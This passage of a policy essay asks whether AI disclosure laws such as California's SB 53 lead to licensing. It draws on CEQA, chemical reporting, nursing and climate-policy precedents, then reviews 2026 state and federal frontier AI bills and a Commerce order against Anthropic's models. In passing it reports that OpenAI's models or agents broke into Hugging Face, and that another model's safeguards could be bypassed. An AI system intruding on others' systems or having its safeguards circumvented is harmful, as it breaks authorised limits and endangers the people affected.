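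The courts went further. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *CEQA's Substantive Mandate Clouded by Appellate Court* (1978), lower courts turned Mosk's sentence about protection into a general rule that agencies must give environmental values predominant weight. In 1974 the state Supreme Court required a full report whenever someone could make a "fair argument" that a project might do significant harm. Standing to sue is broad, and plaintiffs who win can often recover their lawyers' fees, so a neighbour who dislikes a building can delay it cheaply.

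In 2023 an appeals court told the University of California to study the noise that future student tenants might make before it built housing for them in Berkeley. The legislature overrode that decision the same year. In June 2025, six weeks before OpenAI's letter, Newsom signed an exemption for much of the housing built in cities, the first cut that large in the law's 55 years.

### Would SB 53 grow in the same way?

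CEQA grew mainly because judges read an undefined word broadly and private plaintiffs kept bringing them cases. Most of Volokh's mechanisms concern changes in what voters and legislators will support. With CEQA, the legislature backed the expansion only after the court had ruled.

SB 53 leaves judges much less room than CEQA does to broaden the law. It defines the developers it covers by computing operations and annual revenue, so a court can't interpret it to cover small startups. A judge could read some of its vaguer terms broadly, but only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties. A rival company that thinks a developer's safety framework is too thin can complain to the Attorney General, but SB 53 doesn't let it ask a judge to delay a model's release, as CEQA lets a neighbour do with a building project.

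Some private lawsuits are still possible. Employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Someone who had lost money might also try suing under California's unfair competition law, which sometimes lets private plaintiffs rely on breaches of other statutes, but the developer would argue that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General. For an opponent who fears another CEQA, the most important change to watch for is an amendment that lets private citizens enforce the act.

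A bigger problem with using CEQA as a precedent for licensing is that the licensing came first. Mono County already decided who could build at Mammoth Lakes, and the ruling required a report as part of that decision. CEQA therefore shows how a disclosure duty can make an existing permit system slower and easier to challenge in court. AI developers need no permit to release a model, so there is no comparable approval for SB 53's reports to delay. If California introduced licences for AI models, CEQA's history would be a good reason to worry about how long they would take.

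### Three other histories

**Toxic chemicals.** Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. In the 1990s the agency nearly doubled the list of chemicals and added industries such as mining and electricity generation. It loosened some of the reporting rules in 2006, and Congress reversed that in 2009. The law still requires only reports after forty years.

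An opponent of disclosure could point out that the inventory's first national figures, published in 1989, shocked many people, and that members of Congress cited them while debating the Clean Air Act. The 1990 amendments to the act set up controls on 189 toxic air pollutants and required major polluters to hold operating permits. The inventory probably helped to pass the controls, but it is harder to credit it with the permits, because Congress had been using permits against other kinds of pollution since the 1970s. Still, an AI disclosure law could plausibly lead to stricter rules in the same way if the incident reports turn out to be alarming.

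California's breach-notification law, which took effect in July 2003, required businesses to tell people when someone had stolen certain kinds of personal information about them. A 2004 law also required businesses to take reasonable security measures. In 2018 the legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gave people rights to see and delete their data and to sue after some breaches. In 2020 voters approved an initiative that created a privacy agency.

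The later laws built on the earlier ones. The right to sue in the 2018 act uses the 2004 law's definition of personal information, much as one supporter of SB 1047 hoped that later AI laws would reuse its definitions. But legislators passed the 2018 act largely because a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had paid to put a stricter measure on the ballot and agreed to withdraw it if they acted. Europe had just brought in its own privacy rules, and Facebook was facing a scandal over its users' data, so California might well have passed a privacy act that year without any breach law. After more than two decades of growing duties, data brokers have to register with the state, but an ordinary company needs no licence to hold personal data.

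**Nursing.** North Carolina passed the country's first registration law for nurses in 1903, and New York passed its own the same year. New York's law reserved the title of registered nurse for people who met the state's standards, but anyone else could still nurse for pay under another name. In 1938 New York became the first state to require a licence of everyone who nursed for hire, and other states followed. War and a shortage of nurses delayed New York's requirement until the late 1940s.

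In nursing, registration did grow into licensing, over more than 35 years. Nurses' associations campaigned for both laws. Trained nurses gained from a rule that kept untrained competitors out, and registration had helped define who counted as trained, so the early law strengthened a group that wanted the later one.

AI disclosure laws mostly cover companies that don't want licensing. Those companies could change their position, especially if a licence would burden smaller rivals more than them. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023 but later opposed it, and Nair (2026) reports that in September 2026 it endorsed a California bill requiring independent risk assessments. Nair links the endorsement to an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. If that is right, the accident influenced OpenAI's position more than any disclosure law did.

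These three cases can't show what share of small laws lead to licensing. This section includes them because their outcomes differed, and a different selection could have made growth look common or rare. Measuring the share would mean taking every disclosure or registration law passed in some period and tracking them all for decades, which nobody seems to have done. Famous precedents are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember small laws that grew than ones that didn't.

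### Deliberate escalation in climate policy

Research on climate policy comes closer to counting how often weak measures lead to strong ones. Experts in the field also openly recommend that governments start with weak measures to make strong ones possible, which opponents of the AI bills rarely find elsewhere. The strong measure is usually a carbon price, meaning a tax on greenhouse gas emissions or a market in permits to emit them.

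Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, argued that California and the European Union began by supporting clean technologies. This support made the technologies cheaper and built up businesses with an interest in cutting emissions. Most of these policies came before direct carbon pricing.

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, turned the idea into a general model, using Germany and California as examples. Its working paper, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), lists four barriers that an early policy might lower: the cost of cutting emissions, opposition from established industries, weak institutions, and the fear that other places will do nothing. Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018) recommends that policymakers choose today's policy to help remove the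 obstacles to a stricter one.

They also suggest that, to overcome the last barrier, states could "create a patchwork of regulations that hamper commerce", which might push the national government to act. So the patchwork that David Sacks and others complained about does appear in the academic literature as a strategy. The strategy is risky because the national government may block the state laws instead, as the White House tried to do with its order of December 2025.

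The climate mechanisms apply unevenly to AI. A subsidy for solar power creates companies that profit from stricter climate policy. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) argues that the first policies should focus on building and converting interest groups like these, because no strong groups are in favour at the start. SB 53 provides no subsidies, and auditors and compliance firms would be a poor substitute for a solar industry. The mechanism involving weak institutions fits AI better, since officials who handle incident reports would gain some of the experience that Volokh had in mind.

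Early policies can also block later ones. Pahle and colleagues note anecdotal evidence that German renewable energy companies opposed a stricter carbon price because it would have replaced the support they relied on. An AI company that had spent heavily on complying with disclosure rules might likewise defend them against a new system. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), whose advice shaped SB 53, warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that early decisions can create "enduring path dependencies", citing the early internet. Choices that are hard to undo could lead to licensing, or they could leave California with disclosure for good.

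Grist's *Want a global carbon price* reports an earlier paper by Meckling and others, which found that nearly two-thirds of 54 governments with a carbon price before 2013 had first adopted one of two common policies to support renewable energy. This figure covers only governments that ended up with a carbon price, so it doesn't show how often the early policy led to one. To know whether that policy made any difference, we also need to count the governments that adopted it and went no further.

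Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, studied 15 countries that had a national carbon price by the end of 2020 and, by their count, 21 that did not. They divided climate policies into eight types and the economy into six sectors, which gives 48 possible combinations, and counted how many each country had used.

In 12 of the 15 countries with a carbon price, the price tended to come after every other type of policy. The 15 countries had used an average of 29.5 combinations when they adopted it. In 2015, the average year of adoption, countries without a carbon price had used an average of 19.7. When the researchers compared each adopter with randomly chosen countries that had not yet adopted a price, the adopters had used about 11 more combinations.

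This is consistent with a slope, but the gap became smaller and less certain once the researchers allowed for differences such as national income and fossil fuel reserves. A government that already plans a carbon price may also pass other policies to prepare for it, in which case the planned price explains the earlier policies. Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. The 21 countries without a carbon price had used nearly 24 combinations on average by 2020, so many governments had used many other policies without adopting a carbon price.

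The other policies did not generally progress from mild to strict. Binding regulation was usually among the first policies a country adopted, while voluntary agreements tended to come later. Countries also reverse course. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later, and the Roosevelt Institute (2025) describes American climate policy as swinging between carbon pricing and support for green industry.

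The published version of the study, *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (2022), says that sequencing had become an influential story "without much evidence" beyond case studies and particular sectors. The evidence was this limited even though dozens of governments had been passing laws in that field for 30 years. The evidence on frontier AI consists of only three state laws, the oldest signed in 2025.

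### When a mild measure displaces a strong one

In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested the opposite possibility, that people would be less willing to support a carbon tax if they were also offered a painless alternative.

The alternative was a nudge, a small change to how people make a choice that leaves them free to decide. In this case, electricity companies would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they asked for a different one. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* recalls that the economist Richard Thaler had noticed little evidence that nudges crowd out stronger policies. He remarked that the only reference given for the idea was an opinion piece, which Loewenstein had co-written.

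In the first experiments, some participants chose between a tax of $40 per ton of carbon and doing nothing. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and choosing both counted as supporting the tax. Later experiments asked everyone about both policies and varied which came first.

| Participants and comparison | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
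|---|---|---|
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people, half of whom read that the tax would raise everyday costs | 72%; 46% among those who read about costs | 63%; 38% among those who read about costs |
| 802 people, all of whom read about the costs | 45% | 26% |
| The same experiment, with a nudge about pensions instead of energy | 44% | 44% |
| About 400 people, asked about the two policies in different orders | 61% | 43% |
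| About 320 graduates of a public policy school, asked in different orders | 76% | 59% |

The two drops in the second row are small enough that chance could explain them, but the overall pattern is fairly consistent. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. In a separate test, though, a pension nudge reduced support for a higher social security tax from 59% to 41%. More than half of the policy graduates said they had held a job in which they influenced public policy, and the effect appeared among them too.

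The researchers think a nudge gives people false hope that they can solve a problem cheaply. In their last experiment, support for the tax fell from 70% to 60% when people considered the nudge first. When the researchers also explained that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, support for the tax was 72%, and the nudge stayed about as popular as before.

The experiment is directly relevant to the critic's fear that an audit rule for 2030 would make policymakers think they had dealt with AI. It also suggests that supporters of stricter laws can counter this effect by saying what a small law leaves out. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised SB 53 and then listed what the law lacked. Roughly the same kind of information removed the effect in the experiment. A group that celebrates a disclosure law as a landmark might satisfy the public more, and so make licensing less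 likely.

The result seems to contradict Freedman and Fraser's experiments, in which agreeing to a small request made people more willing to grant a large one. But their participants had already done something, such as displaying a sign, and the large request was to do more of it. Here people considered two answers to the same problem, one of which was free.

Legislation differs from both. The choices here were hypothetical, and participants had a reason to prefer the nudge because a carbon tax would have cost them money. Most voters would not pay directly for licensing AI models, so a disclosure law may weaken their support for licensing less. Legislators who want to avoid a fight with the AI industry would have a stronger motive to decide that disclosure was enough.

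### What to expect of an AI disclosure law

A disclosure law is probably most likely to be followed by a broader set of duties. The chemicals inventory expanded to cover more substances and industries, and California's breach law was followed by rules on security and privacy. For SB 53, the equivalent would be more detailed reports, more companies covered or mandatory audits. Even this prediction is weak, because it rests on two cases in which many other things were happening.

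There is less reason to expect licensing. Nurses became licensed because they wanted to be, and polluters came to need permits because Congress was already used to requiring them. An AI law could still lead to licensing after a serious accident or a run of frightening reports, but an accident might create the same demand for licensing in a state with no disclosure law.

The climate research gives some reason to think a disclosure law makes licensing more likely, and the experiments give some reason to think it makes licensing less likely. Neither shows how large the effect would be for AI. Someone who already thought SB 53 made licensing two percentage points more likely has no good grounds here for changing that to 20 points more likely, or to 15 points less likely. The timescales may not apply to AI either. The privacy act came 15 years after the breach law, and nurse licensing came 35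 years after nurse registration, while the companies that SB 53 covers release new models every few months.

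## What followed once frontier AI laws were passed?

New York took 35 years to go from registering nurses to licensing them, and SB 53, the oldest frontier AI law, is barely a year old. But between the opponents' prediction in 2024 and early October 2026, three states passed frontier AI laws, two members of Congress proposed federal rules, and the White House forced a leading AI model off the market.

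If the opponents were right, the rules should have become stricter and moved toward licensing or shutdown powers, and the earlier laws should have helped cause this. Stricter laws alone would not be enough to show that the opponents were right, because something else might have caused them.

### Three state laws

SB 53, the first move after SB 1047, dropped the earlier bill's compulsory audits, its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and its duty to be able to shut a model down. CSIS found that none of the newer bills it compared from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included the shutdown duty, and concluded that the heaviest approaches had failed while moderate ones became law. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim about precedent, that each proposal becomes the minimum for the next. It is weak evidence about the backers' aims, since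 people who wanted licensing could have accepted SB 53 as the best they could get.

New York's amended RAISE Act stayed close to California's law but gave developers less time to report a serious incident. It was weaker in one respect, because legislators removed the first version's whistleblower protections.

The RAISE Act also partly supports the claim that officials can tighten rules without a new vote. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who favours AI safety laws, points out that it gives New York's Department of Financial Services some power to make rules, which the department could use to require fuller disclosure. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) doubts that a state financial regulator could do this very rigorously with software companies in California. Even if it did, the companies would have to report more fully but would still not need permission.

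Mandatory outside review was the obvious next step, and legislators repeatedly proposed it and then dropped it. According to CSIS, the first version of the RAISE Act included the requirement, but it was dropped after fierce opposition. California added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois kept it, with annual audits starting in 2028. A pending Michigan bill would also require outside review, while a pending Massachusetts bill would make it optional.

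Among state laws, Illinois's SB 315 best supports the claim about precedent. Legislators took its definitions and thresholds from two other states' laws and added compulsory audits, which both of those states had rejected. However, SB 1047 had already included compulsory audits before any state passed a frontier AI law, so the idea did not depend on those laws. Illinois legislators also had to vote to impose the audits, so SB 315 does not support the claim about official discretion.

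The audits may also be less strict than they sound. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Bullock notes that the act gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. If that happens, supporters will have a good argument for stricter control of auditors. This would be a version of Volokh's mechanism in which a law that works badly creates demand for a tougher one.

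Nothing so far supports the claim that disclosure duties grow heavier by themselves. About five months after SB 53 took effect, Bullock reported that Elon Musk's company xAI was using a bare-bones framework to comply with the law, describing its safety practices in general terms. He saw no realistic way for California to make the company disclose more. It may be too early to tell, since the ruling that expanded the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) came two years after the act passed.

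### Certifying the auditors

Two California bills from 2025 addressed who would check AI systems. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow independence rules. Neither was among the three state frontier laws that Bullock counted in July 2026.

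Both bills would help build an auditing profession, which supports the claim that regulation creates a constituency. Whether SB 813 was also a step toward licensing depends on what "licensing" means.

Collin McCune and Matt Perault, who work on policy at Andreessen Horowitz, use the word "licensing" broadly. In *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a conversation held after the White House published its ideas for federal legislation in March 2026, they apply it to a rule under which a developer could not release a model until it reached a set score on an official test. They are right, because passing would be a condition of release. But Perault also calls voluntary certification that brings legal protection "a form of licensing", though he immediately concedes that this is probably not exactly the right term. He worries that big companies would find certification easier to get,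 which would put startups at a disadvantage in court.

The worry about competition is reasonable. But counting any voluntary scheme with a valuable reward as licensing makes the prediction that modest bills would lead to licensing much easier to fulfil and much less alarming. Under SB 813, an uncertified developer could still have released its model the same day.

In the same conversation, McCune called innocent-looking bills "wolves in sheep's clothing" that people use as beachheads. But he also listed licensing among the Democratic ideas that probably would not end up in a bill likely to pass. So even an opponent who saw modest bills as a way in did not expect Congress to pass licensing soon.

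### What reached Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Gillian Hadfield defended as the next step after the state laws. Bullock found that the draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. This is strong evidence for the claim about precedent, because a federal bill reused a state law's language and then built on it.

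The draft went further than any state in two ways. First, the Commerce Department could set the "minimum quality" of the documents developers publish. Second, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would license auditors and could revoke their licences. Auditors would judge both whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it had done what it promised. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) puts the penalty at $1 million per violation.

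It is less clear what would happen if an auditor found the precautions inadequate. Hadfield wrote that an attorney general could ask a court to block a dangerous product. Bullock thinks a developer that hired its auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the findings in any meaningful way. CAISI could try to close this gap with its power to make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the system, but Bullock warns that courts have been sceptical of agencies that read their powers so broadly.

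Opponents who worry about official discretion have reason to take that clause seriously, because it grants the kind of open-ended power that California's legislature had removed from SB 1047. Rinehart's warning about aggressive, well-intentioned agencies applies directly to it.

Bullock also explains most explicitly how a modest federal law could lead to a stronger one. He argues that AI may soon require serious intervention, that only the federal government could carry it out, and that expertise takes years to build. Even if officials enforced the law badly at first, it would leave them with the "statutory bones" of a better system. This is Volokh's mechanism of lower costs, and Bullock wants it to work. He writes that state laws, too, "were always meant to lay the foundation for future efforts". His statements support the claim that at least some supporters wanted more, but they don't show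 that those supporters wanted licensing or kept quiet about it.

The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The Washington Examiner reported that it would leave Illinois's law alone. Bullock reads it as displacing all three frontier laws, several others, including part of a Texas law on child abuse material, and any stricter state laws that would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. His reading seems more likely, because the draft treats deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy as part of developing it.

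Many supporters of state regulation therefore saw the draft as a step backwards. Sacha Haworth of the campaign group Tech Oversight Project told Gizmodo that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). Her group's surveys found that 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed weakening their states' protections, but the group was fighting the bill and had chosen the questions.

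On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill narrowed the draft's ban on state laws to those covering transparency, audits and incident reporting, and cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It also added a public register of large developers.

The largest change was a shutdown power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer would get a quick hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

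This power is narrower than the emergency powers in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, but it is still a shutdown power in a bill that grew out of a disclosure law. The bill defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as SB 53. The federal bill uses the figures California chose for deciding what companies must write about to decide when officials may switch off a model. One supporter of SB 1047 had hoped for this kind of reuse.

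The FRONTIER Act is the opponents' best evidence from the whole period, but Congress had not passed it by early October. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Someone who fears shutdown powers might prefer that to an official improvising with older laws.

The table compares each measure with the one it most naturally followed. "Equal" under licensing means that neither measure would make a developer wait for official approval of a model. The Illinois Senate GOP says Illinois usually gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, while CSIS says it gives them 15 days, as in California. Two of the disclosure entries therefore allow for both deadlines.

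| Measure | Compared with | Disclosure | Required testing | Independent audit | Licensing | Shutdown or prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (September 2025) | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Mixed: more public reports, slower incident reports | Weaker | Weaker | Equal | Weaker |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | SB 53 | Stricter | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| SB 315 (July 2026) | RAISE Act | Equal or weaker, depending on the incident deadline | Equal | Stricter | Equal | Equal |
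| SB 813 (proposed) | SB 53 | Equal | Equal | Stricter, but voluntary | Equal | Equal |
| AB 1405 (proposed) | SB 53 | Equal | Equal | Stricter for auditors only | Equal | Equal |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | SB 315 | Stricter on the quality of reports; incident deadline equal or slower | Stricter | Stricter | Equal | Disputed |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026, introduced) | Great American AI Act draft | Stricter | Equal | Roughly equal | Equal | Stricter |

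After SB 53 the rules mostly did get stricter, and the greatest increase was in auditing. The licensing column does not change at all.

Some bills did come closer to a licence or a ban, but they had other origins. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The two senators had proposed licensing in 2023, before any state had a frontier AI bill. McCune and Perault also mention state and federal proposals to stop data centre construction, which McCune considers in effect a ban on AI. Those proposals stem more from electricity prices and local opposition than from safety reports.

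### The order that took Fable 5 off the market

The nearest thing to licensing so far came from the Commerce Department rather than a legislature. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, including foreign employees in its own offices.

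The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. But the company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, according to Fortune (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no specific details about the security concern.

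Anthropic had released Fable to the public three days earlier. On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around the model's safeguards. Cai and Haslett's Politico report, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026), adds that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering the administration's request for feedback. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then held tense calls with Dario Amodei. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names Lutnick among the officials who tried to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

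The two sides gave different accounts of why the talks failed. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other available models could do the same things. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the company warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". David Sacks said that Amodei had refused to act and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness".

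None of these accounts mentions an AI safety group asking for the order. The officials who pressed for it belonged to an administration that had spent months trying to stop state AI laws. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes White House adviser Ryan Baasch as still pushing for federal preemption that month.

State disclosure laws don't seem to have played a part either. The government did not publish its legal reasoning, but according to Just Security, its most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is older than every frontier AI bill. The warning came from a company that had looked at the model, and the affair was over within three days of release, well under the 15 days that SB 53 allows for reporting an incident. Officials might have read something Anthropic published under SB 53 without press accounts mentioning it, but nobody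 involved has said so, and officials did not need such a disclosure to act.

Commentators disagreed about what to call the order. Bullock wrote that the White House had instituted "a de facto licensing regime". "Licensing" is a fair description for these two models, because a company needed official approval before most of the world could use its product. By the end of June, according to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department was authorising release to particular trusted partners. "Regime" is too strong, because the order applied to one company and had no general standard, application process or deadline. In one respect the order was closer to a shutdown power than to licensing, since the government acted against a model that people were already using.

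The order's legal basis may not be secure. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the law governs transfers of sensitive technology, and that Lutnick stretched it to cover the mere use of a model.

That is the best example in this period of officials expanding a power without a vote, as opponents of SB 1047 said the Frontier Model Division would. It supports their general distrust of official discretion. But the power came from a federal trade statute, so rejecting SB 53 or the RAISE Act would not have prevented it.

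The episode is evidence against the claim about precedent. It resembles the second row of the earlier table of invented cases, in which something like licensing was likely whether or not the disclosure bill passed. An opponent might answer that the relevant first step was federal. Five leading developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and early in June an executive order set up a voluntary programme for testing their cyber capabilities. Less than two weeks later, one company faced a compulsory order. This sequence gives the objection some support, but the export power already existed, and a warning as serious as Amazon's could have led the government to use it without any testing programme.

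### Which causes explain the tightening?

The state laws were one of several things that could have led to stricter rules in 2026. AI models had also become much better at attacking computer systems, AI agents had broken into a real company, and some developers had changed their minds about regulation. The order of events helps separate these possible causes.

In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS dates the White House's change of attitude to that release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order so that such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". That would have been licensing, even though the administration was committed to deregulation. But the order it signed in June made testing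 voluntary.

Axios reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took an interest after Bessent raised the danger Mythos posed to the financial system. The new model therefore explains the executive branch's interest much better than any state law does.

It is harder to tell how much the state laws contributed to the federal bills. Bullock recounts that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that preempted state AI laws, and that Trahan said the announcement of Mythos had motivated her. Obernolte would have had much less reason to write a bill without state laws to preempt, but he might not have found a partner without Mythos. Much of the federal bills' text also came from the state laws. The state laws therefore probably made federal regulation more likely, partly because their opponents wanted to preempt them. Pahle and colleagues described this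 patchwork route for climate policy.

The July break-in at Hugging Face came too late to explain most of this. By then, the White House had signed its order and removed Fable, the federal draft was public, and the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315. The break-in could explain some later events, such as OpenAI's September endorsement of a California bill on independent risk assessments.

The shutdown power in the FRONTIER Act looks more like a response to the Fable order than to OpenAI's acknowledgement of its role. The clause lets one official suspend a model and stops all other officials from doing so on the same grounds. OpenAI's acknowledgement came only days before the sponsors introduced the bill, which left very little time to draft a new legal power with hearings and time limits. The Fable order had come six weeks earlier. If the clause was a response to that order, the government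 improvised something like licensing first and members of Congress then proposed rules to contain it, the reverse of the sequence that opponents had predicted.

### How OpenAI came to ask for federal rules

In August 2025, OpenAI warned Newsom against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). Ten months later, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed writing the main requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law. It called them "the foundation for federal frontier safety legislation—not its endpoint". In return, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks.

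The blueprint, dated June 2, called for annual outside audits and, for the most capable models, a mandatory CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology comments that this makes the evaluation closer to "advisory" than "mandatory", and that the rule would constrain developers least when evaluators were busiest. It also warns that preemption could take effect years before CAISI had the methods to replace what the states were doing.

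OpenAI may have had its own reasons to support such rules. It already had to comply in California, and one national standard is cheaper to follow than several local ones, so the state laws had given it more to gain from a federal law. This fits the claim that regulation creates its own constituency, though here the constituency included a company that the laws regulated. More capable models may also have influenced OpenAI, since the blueprint devotes a lot of space to AI systems that speed up the development of other AI systems.

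An opponent could point out that this scheme would be close to licensing. Once every leading model had to undergo a federal evaluation before release, Congress would only need to give the evaluator the power to block releases. The blueprint, which came from the company that had warned about environmental review, also recommends adding to CAISI's responsibilities "incrementally" and leaving it able to take on new ones.

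OpenAI was aware of the danger, at least from the states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised California for starting with disclosure, New York for adopting the approach and Illinois for adding verification. He wrote that states could create a national standard "step by step", but also warned them against "policy creep" and against taking on national security decisions they were not equipped to make.

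On June 10, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a different proposal, a framework under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. Two days later, the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's objection to that order was consistent with its proposal, because it had asked for a testing system and received a letter without details.

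The two companies now both support disclosure, audits and compulsory evaluation, but they disagree about who should make the final decision on release, which is the issue most relevant to licensing. OpenAI wants developers to keep that decision. If Congress takes up licensing, the strongest opponents may therefore include OpenAI, which helped to turn the state disclosure laws into a federal proposal.
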